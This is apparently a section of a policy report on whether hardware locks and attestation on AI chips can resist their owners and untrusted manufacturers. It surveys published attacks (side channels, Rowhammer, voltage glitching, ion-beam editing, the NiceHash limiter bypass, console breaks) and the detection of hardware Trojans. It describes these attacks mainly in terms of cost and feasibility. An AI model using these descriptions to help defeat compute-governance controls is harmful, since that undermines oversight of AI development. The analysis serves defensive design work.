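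Certified security chips can also leak secret keys. In 2024 Thomas Roche, of the French company NinjaLab, extracted a signing key from a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to computers. He used the radio emissions of its Infineon chip to time one step of each signature. The measurements required a few minutes with the opened device and about $11,000 of equipment. The flaw had been in Infineon's code for 14 years and went undetected in about 80 high-level security evaluations.

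Research on attacks against GPUs has mostly looked at secrets other than attestation keys. Gu and colleagues list a 2022 study of electromagnetic side channels among several kinds of attack on Nvidia GPUs, and observe that such attacks typically assume the attacker and victim share a GPU, since the aim is to find out what another user is doing. An owner who wanted to forge reports would need the attestation key, which a small security processor uses only briefly. Noise from the rest of a large GPU might hide that processor's signals, but an owner can keep the rest of the chip idle, request as many signatures as the firmware allows and record the signals for months.

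The YubiKey attack also shows how an attack on one chip can turn into a class break. Roche had to measure each device separately, but the flaw was in a software library that Infineon supplied for many products. Once the method was public, other people could use it on any of those products.

### Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory

Rowhammer attacks need only software. Memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, and reading one row of memory many times in quick succession can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. To prevent this, GDDR6, the type of memory in many Nvidia graphics cards, refreshes the charges in every row within 32 milliseconds, so the attacker has to flip the bit before the next refresh.

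*GPUHammer* (2025) showed that an attacker can flip bits in the memory of the A6000, a workstation GPU. In 2026 several groups used flipped bits to take control of a machine. *GPUBreach* (2026) targets page tables, which Nvidia GPUs keep in their own memory and which record the parts of memory each program may use. Flipping the right bit in a table gives a program access to memory that belongs to other programs or to the system. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes a similar attack, GeForge, which flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX 6000. On the RTX 3060, the attackers gained full control of the host computer.

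Nvidia had recommended error-correcting memory as a defence. It stores extra bits so it can repair one wrong bit and detect two. A miniature version could store 0 as 0000 and 1 as 1111. If one bit of 0000 flips, the result might be 0001, which the memory repairs to 0000. Two flips might give 0011, which is equally close to 0000 and 1111, so the memory reports an error. But three flips might give 0111, which the memory wrongly changes to 1111 while reporting nothing unusual.

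*GPUThor* (2026) uses uneven patterns of rapid reads to flip enough bits to defeat the error correction on GDDR6 workstation cards. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, the researchers confirmed the attack on four models. They found no flips in GDDR7 or in HBM, the memory in data-centre chips such as the A100 and H100. The Next Web also cites a report that the takeover method could work on the A100, which has similar error correction, but an attacker would first need to find a way to flip bits in its HBM.

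These attacks matter less for an owner than for a cloud customer who shares a GPU with strangers, because they give an ordinary user control of the machine, which the owner already has. They could help an owner if a safety mechanism kept its operation count or licence records in ordinary GPU memory, where a flipped bit could change them. Designers can avoid this by keeping such records in a security processor's small protected memory.

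### Cutting into the chip

The most direct way to defeat a lock is to change the circuit. A focused ion beam, which fires charged atoms at a chip, can cut a wire or deposit a new one. Chipmakers use these machines to test corrections to faulty designs, but attackers can also use them to help read stored secrets. In the RP2350 contest, the security company IOActive read the chip's write-once memory using an ion beam and an imaging technique from the semiconductor industry, although at first it could read neighbouring bits only in combination.

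The RP2350 has much larger features than a current AI chip, so editing an H100 would be considerably harder. The cost would depend heavily on how many chips were destroyed in the process. As an invented example, suppose that editing one AI chip takes 16 hours on a machine that rents for $500 an hour, that each chip costs $30,000, and that one attempt in three succeeds. Each unlocked chip would then cost $24,000 for machine time and $60,000 for two ruined chips, or $84,000 in total. Unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $840 million, more than twice their purchase price.

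Given these figures, Ansari's view that even states would not edit thousands of chips seems right. But $84,000 would be a small price for a single key that could sign reports for many machines. The design of the scheme therefore matters as much as the difficulty of opening the chip, because an attacker gains little from extracting a key that is valid for only one registered chip.

### Which attacks spread

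The table sorts the main results by the work needed for each additional chip.

| Attack | Access and cost | Result | Work for each additional chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Memory slot; under €50 | Access to a CPU's protected memory | Fit the device to each server |
| WireTap and TEE.fail | Memory slot; under $1,000 | A CPU attestation key | None, if verifiers accept the same key from many machines |
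| CMP 170HX, by software (Krohn) | Control of the host computer; no special equipment | 64 gigabytes of memory unlocked | Install a changed driver |
| CMP 170HX, by glitching (Kate) | Wires on the card; $8–10 | Fuses changed, up to 80 gigabytes unlocked | Solder, then search for up to 48 hours |
| *GPUThor* | An ordinary program | Control of the GPU and its host | Run the program on a card with vulnerable memory |
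| Ion-beam editing | A bare chip; specialist laboratory | A changed circuit or a stolen secret | Repeat nearly all of the work |

The software attack on the CMP 170HX is a clear class break. GPUThor is close to one, although the weak spots in memory differ from card to card. Ion-beam editing clearly works on only one chip at a time. The interposer attacks on attestation are harder to classify because extracting a key requires work on a particular server, but the researchers could then use that key to sign reports on any CPU until Intel revoked it.

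An attack on one machine does more damage when many machines share the same secret. Secret Network, a blockchain system, gives every participating machine the same master key. Chuang and colleagues obtained the key from one machine and could then read the whole network's confidential data.

Giving each chip its own key and keeping a register would force the attacker to repeat the work for each one, but this may not cost much. At WireTap's speed of 45 minutes per key, extracting keys from 10,000 servers would take 7,500 hours, or about four person-years. If labour costs $100 an hour, that is $75 per server. The glitching attack could also become routine. If an average search took 24 hours and ran unattended, 100 of the cheap boards could process 10,000 cards in 100 days. Accidents might cost more. If one attempt in 20 destroyed a $30,000 chip, the losses would average $1,500 per chip.

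These figures are far below the $20,000 per chip in the earlier example of a laboratory attack. Designers therefore cannot assume that a physical attack is too expensive to repeat just because someone has to do it by hand. A good enclosure would make the attack harder to repeat, because it would cover the wiring that interposers and glitching boards need to reach. The attacker would have to get through thousands of enclosures without triggering them.

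### False reports and working locks

The interposer attacks show that an owner with modest skill and money can forge the reports of current server CPUs. They do not show that the owner can forge a GPU's own report. The H100 holds its attestation key inside the chip, where an interposer on the server's memory cannot reach it. A safety mechanism that relied only on the GPU's key, and never sent secrets to outside memory, would avoid the weakness that TEE.fail exploits. But a regulator who wants to know what software the machine is running also needs the CPU's report.

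Forging a report does not by itself unlock a chip. In most of Petrie's licensing designs, the chip holds no secret that would let an attacker sign a new licence. This protection is weaker if the regulator grants licences based on evidence of good behaviour, as in the proposal to renew a licence only after seeing a record from a TEE. An owner who can forge that record will receive a real licence that unlocks the chip.

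To run the chip without a licence, the owner has to attack the licence check. The GA100 and the Tegra X2 show that cheap glitches can defeat locks in commercial Nvidia chips. Both locks depended on fuses, and Nvidia could sell both products without making the locks resist a determined owner. It is uncertain how much better a purpose-built lock would do. Glitch detectors, repeated checks and thousands of separate security blocks should all make an attack more expensive, but until someone builds such a chip and lets skilled attackers try to break it, estimates of that expense will rest mainly on the designers' reasoning.

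## How locks on consumer chips have held up after sale

Products already on the market show whether people try to break their locks, how long it takes, and what the manufacturer can do afterwards, while laboratory attacks show what skilled people can do to a chip. Graphics cards and game consoles are especially relevant because the people trying to unlock them usually own them, as they would with an AI chip.

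### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The closest precedent is a limit Nvidia placed on its own graphics cards in 2021. At the time, people could earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by "mining", a repetitive calculation that graphics cards do well, and miners were competing with gamers for scarce cards. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the driver for Nvidia's new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. The card went on sale on 25 February.

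Nvidia said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented users from removing the RTX 3060's anti-mining limiter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hacks Its Own GeForce RTX 3060 Anti-Mining Lock (Updated)*. Less than three weeks after the launch, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver containing internal code that switched the limiter off in some configurations, as Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. The cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia withdrew it, but copies were already circulating and had no expiry date. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and because some of the limiter's other checks still worked.

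Petrie's firmware licences could fail in the same way if a manufacturer signed a faulty version. An expiry date, like the one proposed for flexHEG rules, would have made the leaked driver useless after a few months.

In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to three more models. Wuebbling specified in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the limiter applied only to newly made cards, so cards already sold kept their full speed.

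Programmers then got around the limiter by changing the mining software. In August the program NBMiner raised the mining speed of limited cards from 50% to 68–70% of normal, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). Another program, T-Rex, left the limiter in place and used the remaining 30% of the card's capacity to mine a second currency.

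On 7 May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released a full bypass of Nvidia's cryptocurrency mining limiter, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* describes a test in which an RTX 3080 Ti's speed rose from 77 million to about 109 million calculations per second. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* mentions a couple of RTX 3060 owners who saw no improvement. The bypass also did not work on two newer models, which had a third version of the limiter. Twelve days after the first release, NiceHash restored 90% of their speed too, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

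This was a class break, in which a few programmers did the difficult work and other miners only had to download the result. The main risk to those miners was a fake unlocking tool that was malware.

The limiter did partly work, however. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* recounts that Ethereum stopped paying for mining on 15 September 2022. Nvidia reportedly dropped the limiter from its driver the next month. Nvidia therefore needed it for just under 19 months, and apart from the leaked driver, no one had a full bypass for the first 14. A miner may decide not to buy a card that earns 30% less, but a 30% slowdown would not prevent a forbidden training run, because a developer could use 43% more chips or wait 43% longer.

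The episode is also a rare test of whether a chip can keep detecting a particular kind of work when users want to disguise it. Ethereum mining should have been easy to detect, since every miner had to perform the same published calculation. AI developers have far more freedom to rearrange their work, which is a reason for caution about the 95% accuracy that Heim and colleagues reported for detecting AI training.

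Nvidia may have returned to this approach with the RTX 5090D, a gaming card for China. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* relays a forum user's report that the driver restricts the card when it detects mining or some AI work, though apparently not generative AI. The user also found that several of the cards would not work together. If the report is right, Nvidia has already sold a card with a crude on-chip limit on AI computing.

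### The stolen signing certificates

In early 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and stole data, including two code-signing certificates with their private keys. Software makers use such certificates to show Windows that a program comes from them. Lapsus$ published the certificates, and ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* says malware signed with them appeared a day later.

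Both certificates had already expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018. According to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*, the older one was still useful because Microsoft had decided in 2015 to keep accepting drivers with certificates from before 29 July of that year, so that old devices would continue to work. All the malware found at the time used the older certificate.

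The Nvidia certificates that Lapsus$ released were of limited use. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* notes that newer versions of Windows 10 with secure boot switched on require drivers to have a stricter type of certificate, which Lapsus$ had not released. They also did not give anyone control over Nvidia's GPUs, because a GPU checks its firmware against different keys, and there is no public evidence that those leaked. Lapsus$ threatened to publish a bypass for the mining limiter, but apparently never did.

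An AI chip scheme would depend on similar keys, and the thieves in this case seem to have been teenagers. Nvidia probably guards its firmware keys much more carefully than old Windows certificates, so the theft is little evidence of how easily those keys could be stolen. It better shows how hard it is to recover from a theft. The certificates' expiry dates did not help while Windows ignored them, and Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* notes that a certificate is revoked only after someone notices malware signed with it and alerts Microsoft. A state that stole a licence-signing key would try to keep its use of the key from being noticed.

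### A mining card that became an AI chip

When Nvidia introduced the limiter, it also began selling separate cards for miners. One was the CMP 170HX, the restricted version of the A100 that Kate and Krohn unlocked. It launched on 1 September 2021, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX 8 GB*. The earliest full software unlock on the public record dates from June 2026, when Jon Pry of Arizona State University published a paper on it, according to King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears!* (2026). That was four years and nine months after the launch, far longer than the mining limiter lasted.

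For much of that time, few people had a reason to attack the card, because its buyers were miners and Nvidia had restricted the functions that miners didn't need. The card cost about $5,000 new, but its second-hand price fell to $400–500 after Ethereum stopped rewarding mining, and people who wanted cheap hardware for AI became interested. Some had already recovered part of its speed by rewriting programs to avoid an instruction that Nvidia had slowed down. After Pry's paper, asking prices on eBay rose to around $1,500. By November, the Tom's Hardware article *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* was comparing a $2,500 card with a $20,000 A100.

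Pry exploited a mistake in the signature-checking code. The GPU's security processor copied signature data into its memory without checking the length, so data that was too long overwrote the memory next to it. The processor had a safeguard to detect this, which compared a marker in memory with a reference copy. But the reference copy was in the same writable memory, so an attacker could overwrite both with the same value and the comparison would pass.

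The unlock was incomplete. A user who rented eight unlocked cards in July 2026 reports in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, that 16-bit calculations ran at about 163 trillion operations per second, but 8-bit integer calculations reached only 44 trillion. On an A100, 8-bit integer calculations are twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

These prices weaken the argument from O'Gara and colleagues that an attack on AI chips should lose its value as the chips go out of use after around three years. The CMP 170HX was almost five years old when Pry unlocked it, and the unlock made it more valuable. Older chips matter less for training the most capable models, but a scheme meant to control smaller developers would have to keep working on second-hand chips.

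### The first Nintendo Switch and the Xbox One

Console makers lock their products so that only approved games will run. They have to defend the lock for years against owners who have the machine at home and can share what they learn.

Nvidia also made the Nintendo Switch's main processor, which is related to the car processor whose boot protection researchers later defeated with a voltage glitch. The Switch went on sale in March 2017, and in April 2018 hackers published a way to run their own code on it. vbe0201's *How Not to Provide Secure Access to a Secret* describes the flaw as a bug in the console's foundation. The flaw was in the permanent program that runs first when the console starts, which could receive software through the USB port in recovery mode. The program accepted whatever length the sender specified for a message. A false length made it copy too much data and overwrite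 its own working memory, and the console then ran the owner's code before checking any signature.

Nobody can rewrite that program after the chip leaves the factory. This helps protect the root of trust from tampering, but it also meant that Nintendo could not repair the consoles it had already sold. The company changed the chips in new consoles later in 2018, and the software attack did not work on those.

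Microsoft's Xbox One, released in November 2013, lasted far longer. Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived* (2026) mentions a 2019 talk in which the security engineer Tony Chen explained how Microsoft had tried to improve on the security of its earlier consoles. Microsoft designed the Xbox One to prevent the reset-signal attack that had defeated the Xbox 360. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* lists other defences, including error checks on the instructions the chip reads, disabled test connections, and random delays that make it harder to time a glitch.

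In early 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated Bliss, an attack that TechSpot describes as the first public, reproducible breach of the Xbox One's hardware defences. It uses two voltage glitches in quick succession. According to an account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, the first glitch makes the chip skip part of its memory protection setup, and the second disturbs a copying step so that the chip jumps to data the attacker controls. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that Microsoft cannot patch the flaw and that the attack works only on the original model.

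Finding the right timing took between about 100,000 and several million restarts, guided by measurements of the chip's power use. If a restart took one second, a machine could do a million in 12 days without supervision. Random delays on an AI chip would likewise slow an attacker down, but a state could run the search on hundreds of chips at once.

By the time of the attack, Microsoft had been selling the Xbox One's successor for more than five years, so the lock had outlasted the period when it mattered most to the company. This is the best evidence from consumer products that a manufacturer can keep a cheap device locked while its owner has unlimited physical access.

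### Why payment cards have done better

Banks have used small, inexpensive chips in payment cards for decades, even though criminals have good reason to attack them. Each chip holds a secret key that it shares with the bank. For each purchase, the chip uses the key to compute a code from details such as the amount, a number generated by the shop's terminal and a counter that increases with every transaction. The bank does the same calculation and compares the results, so a thief who records one code cannot use it for another purchase.

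The chip-and-PIN system has had serious flaws. In 2010, researchers at the University of Cambridge showed that a device placed between a stolen card and a terminal could make the terminal accept any PIN, and criminals in France later used the method. But they needed a new stolen card each time, and the bank could block a card as soon as its owner reported the theft. Banks could also check transaction records for inconsistencies without replacing every card.

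Banks check most purchases online, so a compromised card is useful only until they notice. Cards expire after a few years, so banks can regularly introduce better chips. The key from one card gives access to one account with a spending limit, so an expensive laboratory attack would rarely pay for itself.

Pay-TV companies used similar chips in their subscriber cards, but pirates broke them repeatedly. Much of the difference comes from the systems around the chips. A satellite sends the same signal to every home and receives nothing back. A pirate who extracted the right secret from one card could therefore make thousands of working copies, and the broadcaster had no direct way to see who was using them.

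Phone security also benefits from frequent replacement. In 2019, a researcher published a flaw in the permanent boot program of iPhones introduced between 2011 and 2017. Apple could not fix the flaw in those phones, but newer models did not have it, and the affected phones gradually went out of use.

An AI chip scheme could copy several features of payment cards, such as separate keys, regular online renewal and a register of devices. But a payment card is worthless without the bank, which holds the money and decides whether to release it. An AI chip does useful work wherever it is, so if the owner disables its lock, the regulator has nothing left to withhold. Cardholders also rarely attack their own cards, since extracting the key to their own account brings them little benefit.

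### How the locks compare

Times in the table run from the product's first sale, except those for payment cards, which run from 2006, when the UK began requiring PINs for most card purchases.

| Product and lock | Who attacked it | Time to first public break | Did it work on every unit? | Could the maker repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060: mining speed | Nobody; Nvidia released the driver by mistake | Under 3 weeks | No, only in some Windows configurations | No; copies of the driver kept working |
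| Later limited RTX 30 cards: mining speed | Mining software companies | Under 3 months for a partial bypass, almost a year for a full one | Most models, with some failures | Nvidia changed the limiter in new models; NiceHash bypassed 90% of it within five months |
| CMP 170HX: memory and computing speed | Academics and hobbyists | 4 years 9 months for a full software unlock | Most cards, with varying amounts of usable memory | Not if owners kept the old firmware |
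| Nintendo Switch: approved software only | Hobbyists | About 14 months | Every console made before the 2018 change | Only in new consoles |
| Xbox One: approved software only | A security researcher | Over 12 years | Original model only | No |
| Payment cards: PIN check | Academics, then criminals | About 4 years | Many cards, but each attack needed a stolen one | Yes, through bank checks and replacement cards |

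In most of these cases, the manufacturer could improve the next product but not the ones already sold. Banks did better because they controlled something the attacker still needed. Petrie's expiring licences are meant to give a regulator similar control, but they work only while the chip's licence check remains intact.

### What changes when the product is an AI chip

AI chips are easier to protect than consumer chips in some ways. A regulator could visit the few hundred data centres that contain most of the chips in a large cluster programme, whereas Microsoft could not inspect consoles in millions of homes. A $30,000 chip can carry protection that would be too expensive for a games console. Its owner is often a well-known company that wants to keep buying chips and avoid legal action, while someone who unlocked a graphics card to mine Ethereum risked little more than a voided warranty.

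The rewards for unlocking an AI chip are also larger than for a consumer chip. Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 without the limiter earned about $5 a day in profit. If the limiter halved that, removing it was worth roughly $900 a year. An AI chip that rents for $2 an hour would bring in about $17,500 a year if it were always busy, so unlocking one that would otherwise stand idle would be worth around 19 times as much. For an owner with 10,000 chips, the total would be $175 million a year, enough to pay for a specialist laboratory. A state might want the chips for military reasons and spend more on unlocking them than they could earn.

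Hobbyists and academics usually publish their results, and some warn the manufacturer first, but an intelligence service would keep its method secret for as long as it could. Someone may have broken each lock earlier without telling anyone, so the times in the table are the longest that each lock could have lasted.

Well-known cases overrepresent locks that failed. News outlets report when someone breaks a console's lock, but rarely when a lock in an industrial controller works for ten years, and nobody keeps a complete list of products whose owners tried to unlock them and gave up. Six well-known cases therefore don't establish a failure rate for locks in general, let alone for one designed with an AI chip's budget.

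How long a lock lasts also depends on how much people want to open it. The CMP 170HX looked secure until its memory became valuable for AI. Low demand may also have helped protect the Xbox One, because from 2016 Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a separate developer mode, which gave hobbyists less reason to attack the main system. AI chips would be worth unlocking from the day they went on sale, so their designers should not count on a lock lasting twelve years, as the Xbox One's did.

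## Checking that a chip contains only what its maker says

Besides the owner, the company that designs a chip or the factory that produces it could defeat an on-chip safety mechanism by building in a way around it. A regulator who relies on the mechanism would want to rule this out. A foreign buyer worries instead that the chip contains a hidden circuit for spying on its owner or switching the chip off. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out that users of today's secure processors have to trust both the manufacturer and the physical chip, which could be unsound even if the manufacturer is honest.

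A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. It can stay inactive until a rare signal arrives, so ordinary testing is unlikely to find it. If the signal is one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers per second would need 585 years to try them all.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) surveys the available checks from design through manufacture and concludes that no single technique provides enough protection. It recommends combining several checks and using the strictest ones on the chips where an attack would do the most harm. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites the survey as a reason to avoid relying on a chip that both sides must trust. It lists three of the attacks the survey covers: malicious design blocks bought from another company, changes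 to the silicon's doping, and swapping the die (the piece of silicon) inside a package. No update can repair any of these once the chip is in use.

### Open designs and formal proofs

The checks have to start with a design that the distrustful party can read, so Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor's design to be public. A company like Nvidia would be much less willing to publish the design of a whole accelerator, because competitors could copy it.

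Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, an essay on secure processors for blockchains, argues that a verifiable supply chain is achievable. Flashbots wants a trustworthy blueprint, a way to compare chips with it, a way to tell whether any keys built into a chip are trustworthy, and a reason for users to believe the inspectors. To meet the last requirement, rival states would probably each inspect chips in their own laboratories.

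Someone reading a chip's design can miss mistakes or tricks in it. Formal verification uses software to prove that a design obeys a rule for every possible input. For a licence check, the rule might be that the allowance increases only if the signature is valid. Testing couldn't prove this because it could try only a tiny fraction of the possible signatures.

*Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) describes several limits of the method. Proofs take a lot of computation for large designs. Engineers must specify precisely what the chip should and shouldn't do, so a Trojan that breaks none of their rules goes undetected. Many methods also compare the design with a trusted reference, which may not exist.

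These limits are a reason to keep security parts small. One of Petrie's security blocks has about 9,000 logic gates, so proving that it handles licences correctly should be far easier than proving anything about an entire H100. But the proof would cover only the block. A circuit elsewhere on the chip could still carry data around it, so someone also has to check how the block connects to the rest of the chip.

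### From the design file to the factory

Most chip designers don't own a factory. They send a foundry a layout file that specifies the shape and position of every component, and the foundry uses it to make masks, the stencils for projecting the pattern onto silicon. Anyone who can alter the file before the foundry makes the masks can alter every chip made from them. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) notes that this could be one foundry employee or an outsider who breaks into the system for submitting files. The rest of the foundry's staff would then produce the altered chip without knowing about the change.

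Signed layout files, restricted access and a record of every change would make this harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that international inspectors also review chip designs, watch factories with cameras, interview employees and audit inventories. It rates factory inspections as highly feasible and achievable in under a year.

Inspectors can count wafers and control who handles the masks, but they cannot see what a machine is doing to each transistor. People at several stages could also collude. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of Trojans mainly in design and manufacturing. For these reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* proposes that inspectors check a few randomly chosen finished chips against the design.

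### Forty altered cells

The best public test of such a check is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues in Germany and Belgium. It used four chips that Moos had designed earlier, each from a different manufacturing generation. The industry names these generations in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones.

Since nobody can rebuild a finished chip, the red team changed the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The team made ten changes per chip, adding logic cells (small ready-made circuits that each perform one logical operation) in places meant for filler or replacing one cell with another. The blue team then had to find where the chips differed from the files, without knowing what the changes were.

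The blue team removed the silicon from the back of each chip by milling and etching, and photographed the lowest layer of circuits with a scanning electron microscope. Its software stitched the images together, lined them up with the design file and cropped out each cell. It then compared each cell with a reference image of the type listed in the file for that position.

| Generation | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
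|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, where a speck of dust can hide a row of cells. The researchers expected cleaner rooms, better microscopes and improved software to help.

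Finding 37 tiny changes among 3.4 million cells is impressive, but an AI chip is much larger. The imaged area of the 28 nm chip was just under one square millimetre, while a large AI chip covers around 800. At the same speed, one microscope would need about 3.4 years to image it, and 100 microscopes would need about 12 days. Newer chips also have finer features, so imaging the same area takes more images. If an AI chip had a billion logic cells, the false alarm rate from the 28 nm chip would produce about 245,000 false alarms. Checking them at a minute each would take around two person-years.

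A government could afford to check a few samples of an important chip this way. It would be much cheaper to put the safety mechanism on a small, separate chip from an older generation and inspect that chip thoroughly. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, favour a similar approach that uses narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and one data centre that all sides have checked. They think states would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing this way.

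### Cells that look the same

The red team placed its changes at random, but a real attacker would choose the replacements that are hardest to see. Dorschel and colleagues used the same images to test how well this would work.

The software compares vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots in each cell. For each type of cell, it combines 50 examples to remove dust and noise, then scores how closely the dot pattern matches those of other types. If two cells have 16 dots between them and 12 line up, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

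The new method found all 40 original changes, including the three that the 2023 team missed. But it also identified pairs of cells that have different functions but identical patterns. There were five such pairs in the 28 nm library, one each at 90 and 40 nm, and none at 65 nm, although one pair there scored 0.97. Most of the closest matches were opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0. A sharper image of the same layer would not help tell the cells in an identical pair apart, because it would show the same dots for both.

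The researchers then designed a backdoor for Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, made the circuit that checks a program's permissions approve every request. They simulated the altered processor but did not manufacture it. The backdoor has no hidden trigger, so anyone who tested a forbidden request would notice it. A stealthier version would need many more changes, giving inspectors more to find.

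Designers can prevent these swaps by avoiding the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer look identical to a cell in the design. Avoiding these cell types increased the 28 nm processor's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. Designers have to do this before production, so it doesn't help with chips already sold.

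There is much less evidence for the newest chips. Neither study imaged anything below 28 nm, while the H100 is a 4 nm-class chip. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become even harder to tell apart as they shrink, but they had only one library from each generation. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports a contest at 7 nm in which 23 designers in four teams tried to make chip layouts resistant to Trojans. A red team of three found exploitable weaknesses in even the best layouts. The contest shows how hard it is to keep a Trojan out, but because it used design files, it doesn't show whether a microscope would find one in a finished chip.

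### Changes to doping and swapped dies

Some Trojans leave every cell and wire in place. Manufacturers control how silicon conducts by doping it, which means adding small amounts of other elements. Changing a transistor's doping can leave it permanently on or off without changing its shape.

Suppose a chip makes a secret key from 128 random bits, and a doping change fixes 96 of them. An attacker who knows about the change has only 2³², or 4.3 billion, keys to try, which takes 72 minutes at a million per second. The chip would still produce valid signatures, and nobody would notice the pattern because the key would never leave the chip.

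*Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level* (Schneier on Security, 2018) quotes the abstract of the paper that introduced doping Trojans, according to which nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice. This is weak reassurance, since a successful Trojan would be hard to find and its maker would keep quiet about it.

Special electron-microscope methods can show differences in doping. However, *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) called this extremely difficult in practice for large, modern designs. Dorschel and colleagues still expect it to be costly across a whole chip and suggest it as an extra check when the stakes justify the expense.

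Measuring a chip's power consumption or timing can reveal Trojans without images. But according to the 2015 paper, these measurements typically miss Trojans smaller than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the original design. For an H100, with 80 billion transistors, that is 8 to 80 million transistors. A whole security block in Petrie's design needs only about 40,000, so a Trojan large enough to interfere with one could be far too small to detect. The manufacturer could add circuits to detect Trojans, but whoever alters the chip could alter those too.

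An attacker can swap the die without any subtle engineering, by removing the genuine silicon from its package, or obtaining an empty package, and fitting a different die. The markings on the package are still genuine. Modern AI chips give attackers more opportunities to do this because each package contains several dies, including memory, that may come from different factories. TechWorks' *Securing the Silicon Supply Chain*, an industry article, therefore recommends giving each die its own verifiable identity. X-rays could reveal an obvious substitute, but a die with the same outline and a few altered circuits would be much harder to spot.

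### Why a clean sample doesn't clear the chip in the rack

Detailed imaging is the most thorough test, but it destroys the chip. Inspectors therefore have to infer that the remaining chips match the ones they took apart.

How reliably inspectors can judge a batch from a sample depends on the attack. If someone altered the masks, every chip made from them has the same Trojan, so inspecting one chip is enough to find it if the images can show it. But a small sample will probably miss every altered chip if someone swapped the dies in only 50 out of 10,000. A foundry could also use the approved masks for the batch it expects inspectors to sample and different ones for a later batch. Inspectors therefore need to choose the samples themselves after production and keep the remaining chips from being altered or replaced before installation.

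A non-destructive scan would avoid the problem, but according to Dorschel and colleagues, X-ray methods with enough detail have so far needed a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. A scheme with 100,000 chips could not scan them all this way. Other non-destructive methods show less detail.

Inspectors can instead measure each chip electrically and compare it with the samples. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) lists the usual measurements, including leakage current, timing and the voltage at which transistors switch on. These work on finished chips and don't require the design files. They would probably detect a completely different die, but are much less likely to detect a few altered cells.

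Matching also requires an identifier that no one can easily move to another chip. A serial number printed on the package is easy to copy, so a physically unclonable function in the silicon is better, especially if inspectors record its responses to test inputs at the factory. Even then, an altered chip might store the expected responses and replay them. Inspectors could guard against this by recording responses to many inputs and keeping both the inputs and responses secret until the check.

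### Copied identities and false markings

Counterfeiters usually deceive the buyer by putting new markings on a used or slower chip or by selling a clone. Kate's unlocked mining cards, which cost a fraction as much as an A100, show why someone might try this with AI chips. Under a registration scheme, the owner might also want to deceive an inspector. The owner could put the markings of a registered H100 on a broken or older card, leave that card in the rack and use the real chip elsewhere. An inspector who only reads labels would record the registered H100 as present.

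A unique key in each chip makes both tricks harder. If the manufacturer has registered the matching public keys, a relabelled card will fail attestation. The inspector should also make the card do a demanding calculation, in case someone has hidden a small device holding a stolen key inside a weaker card.

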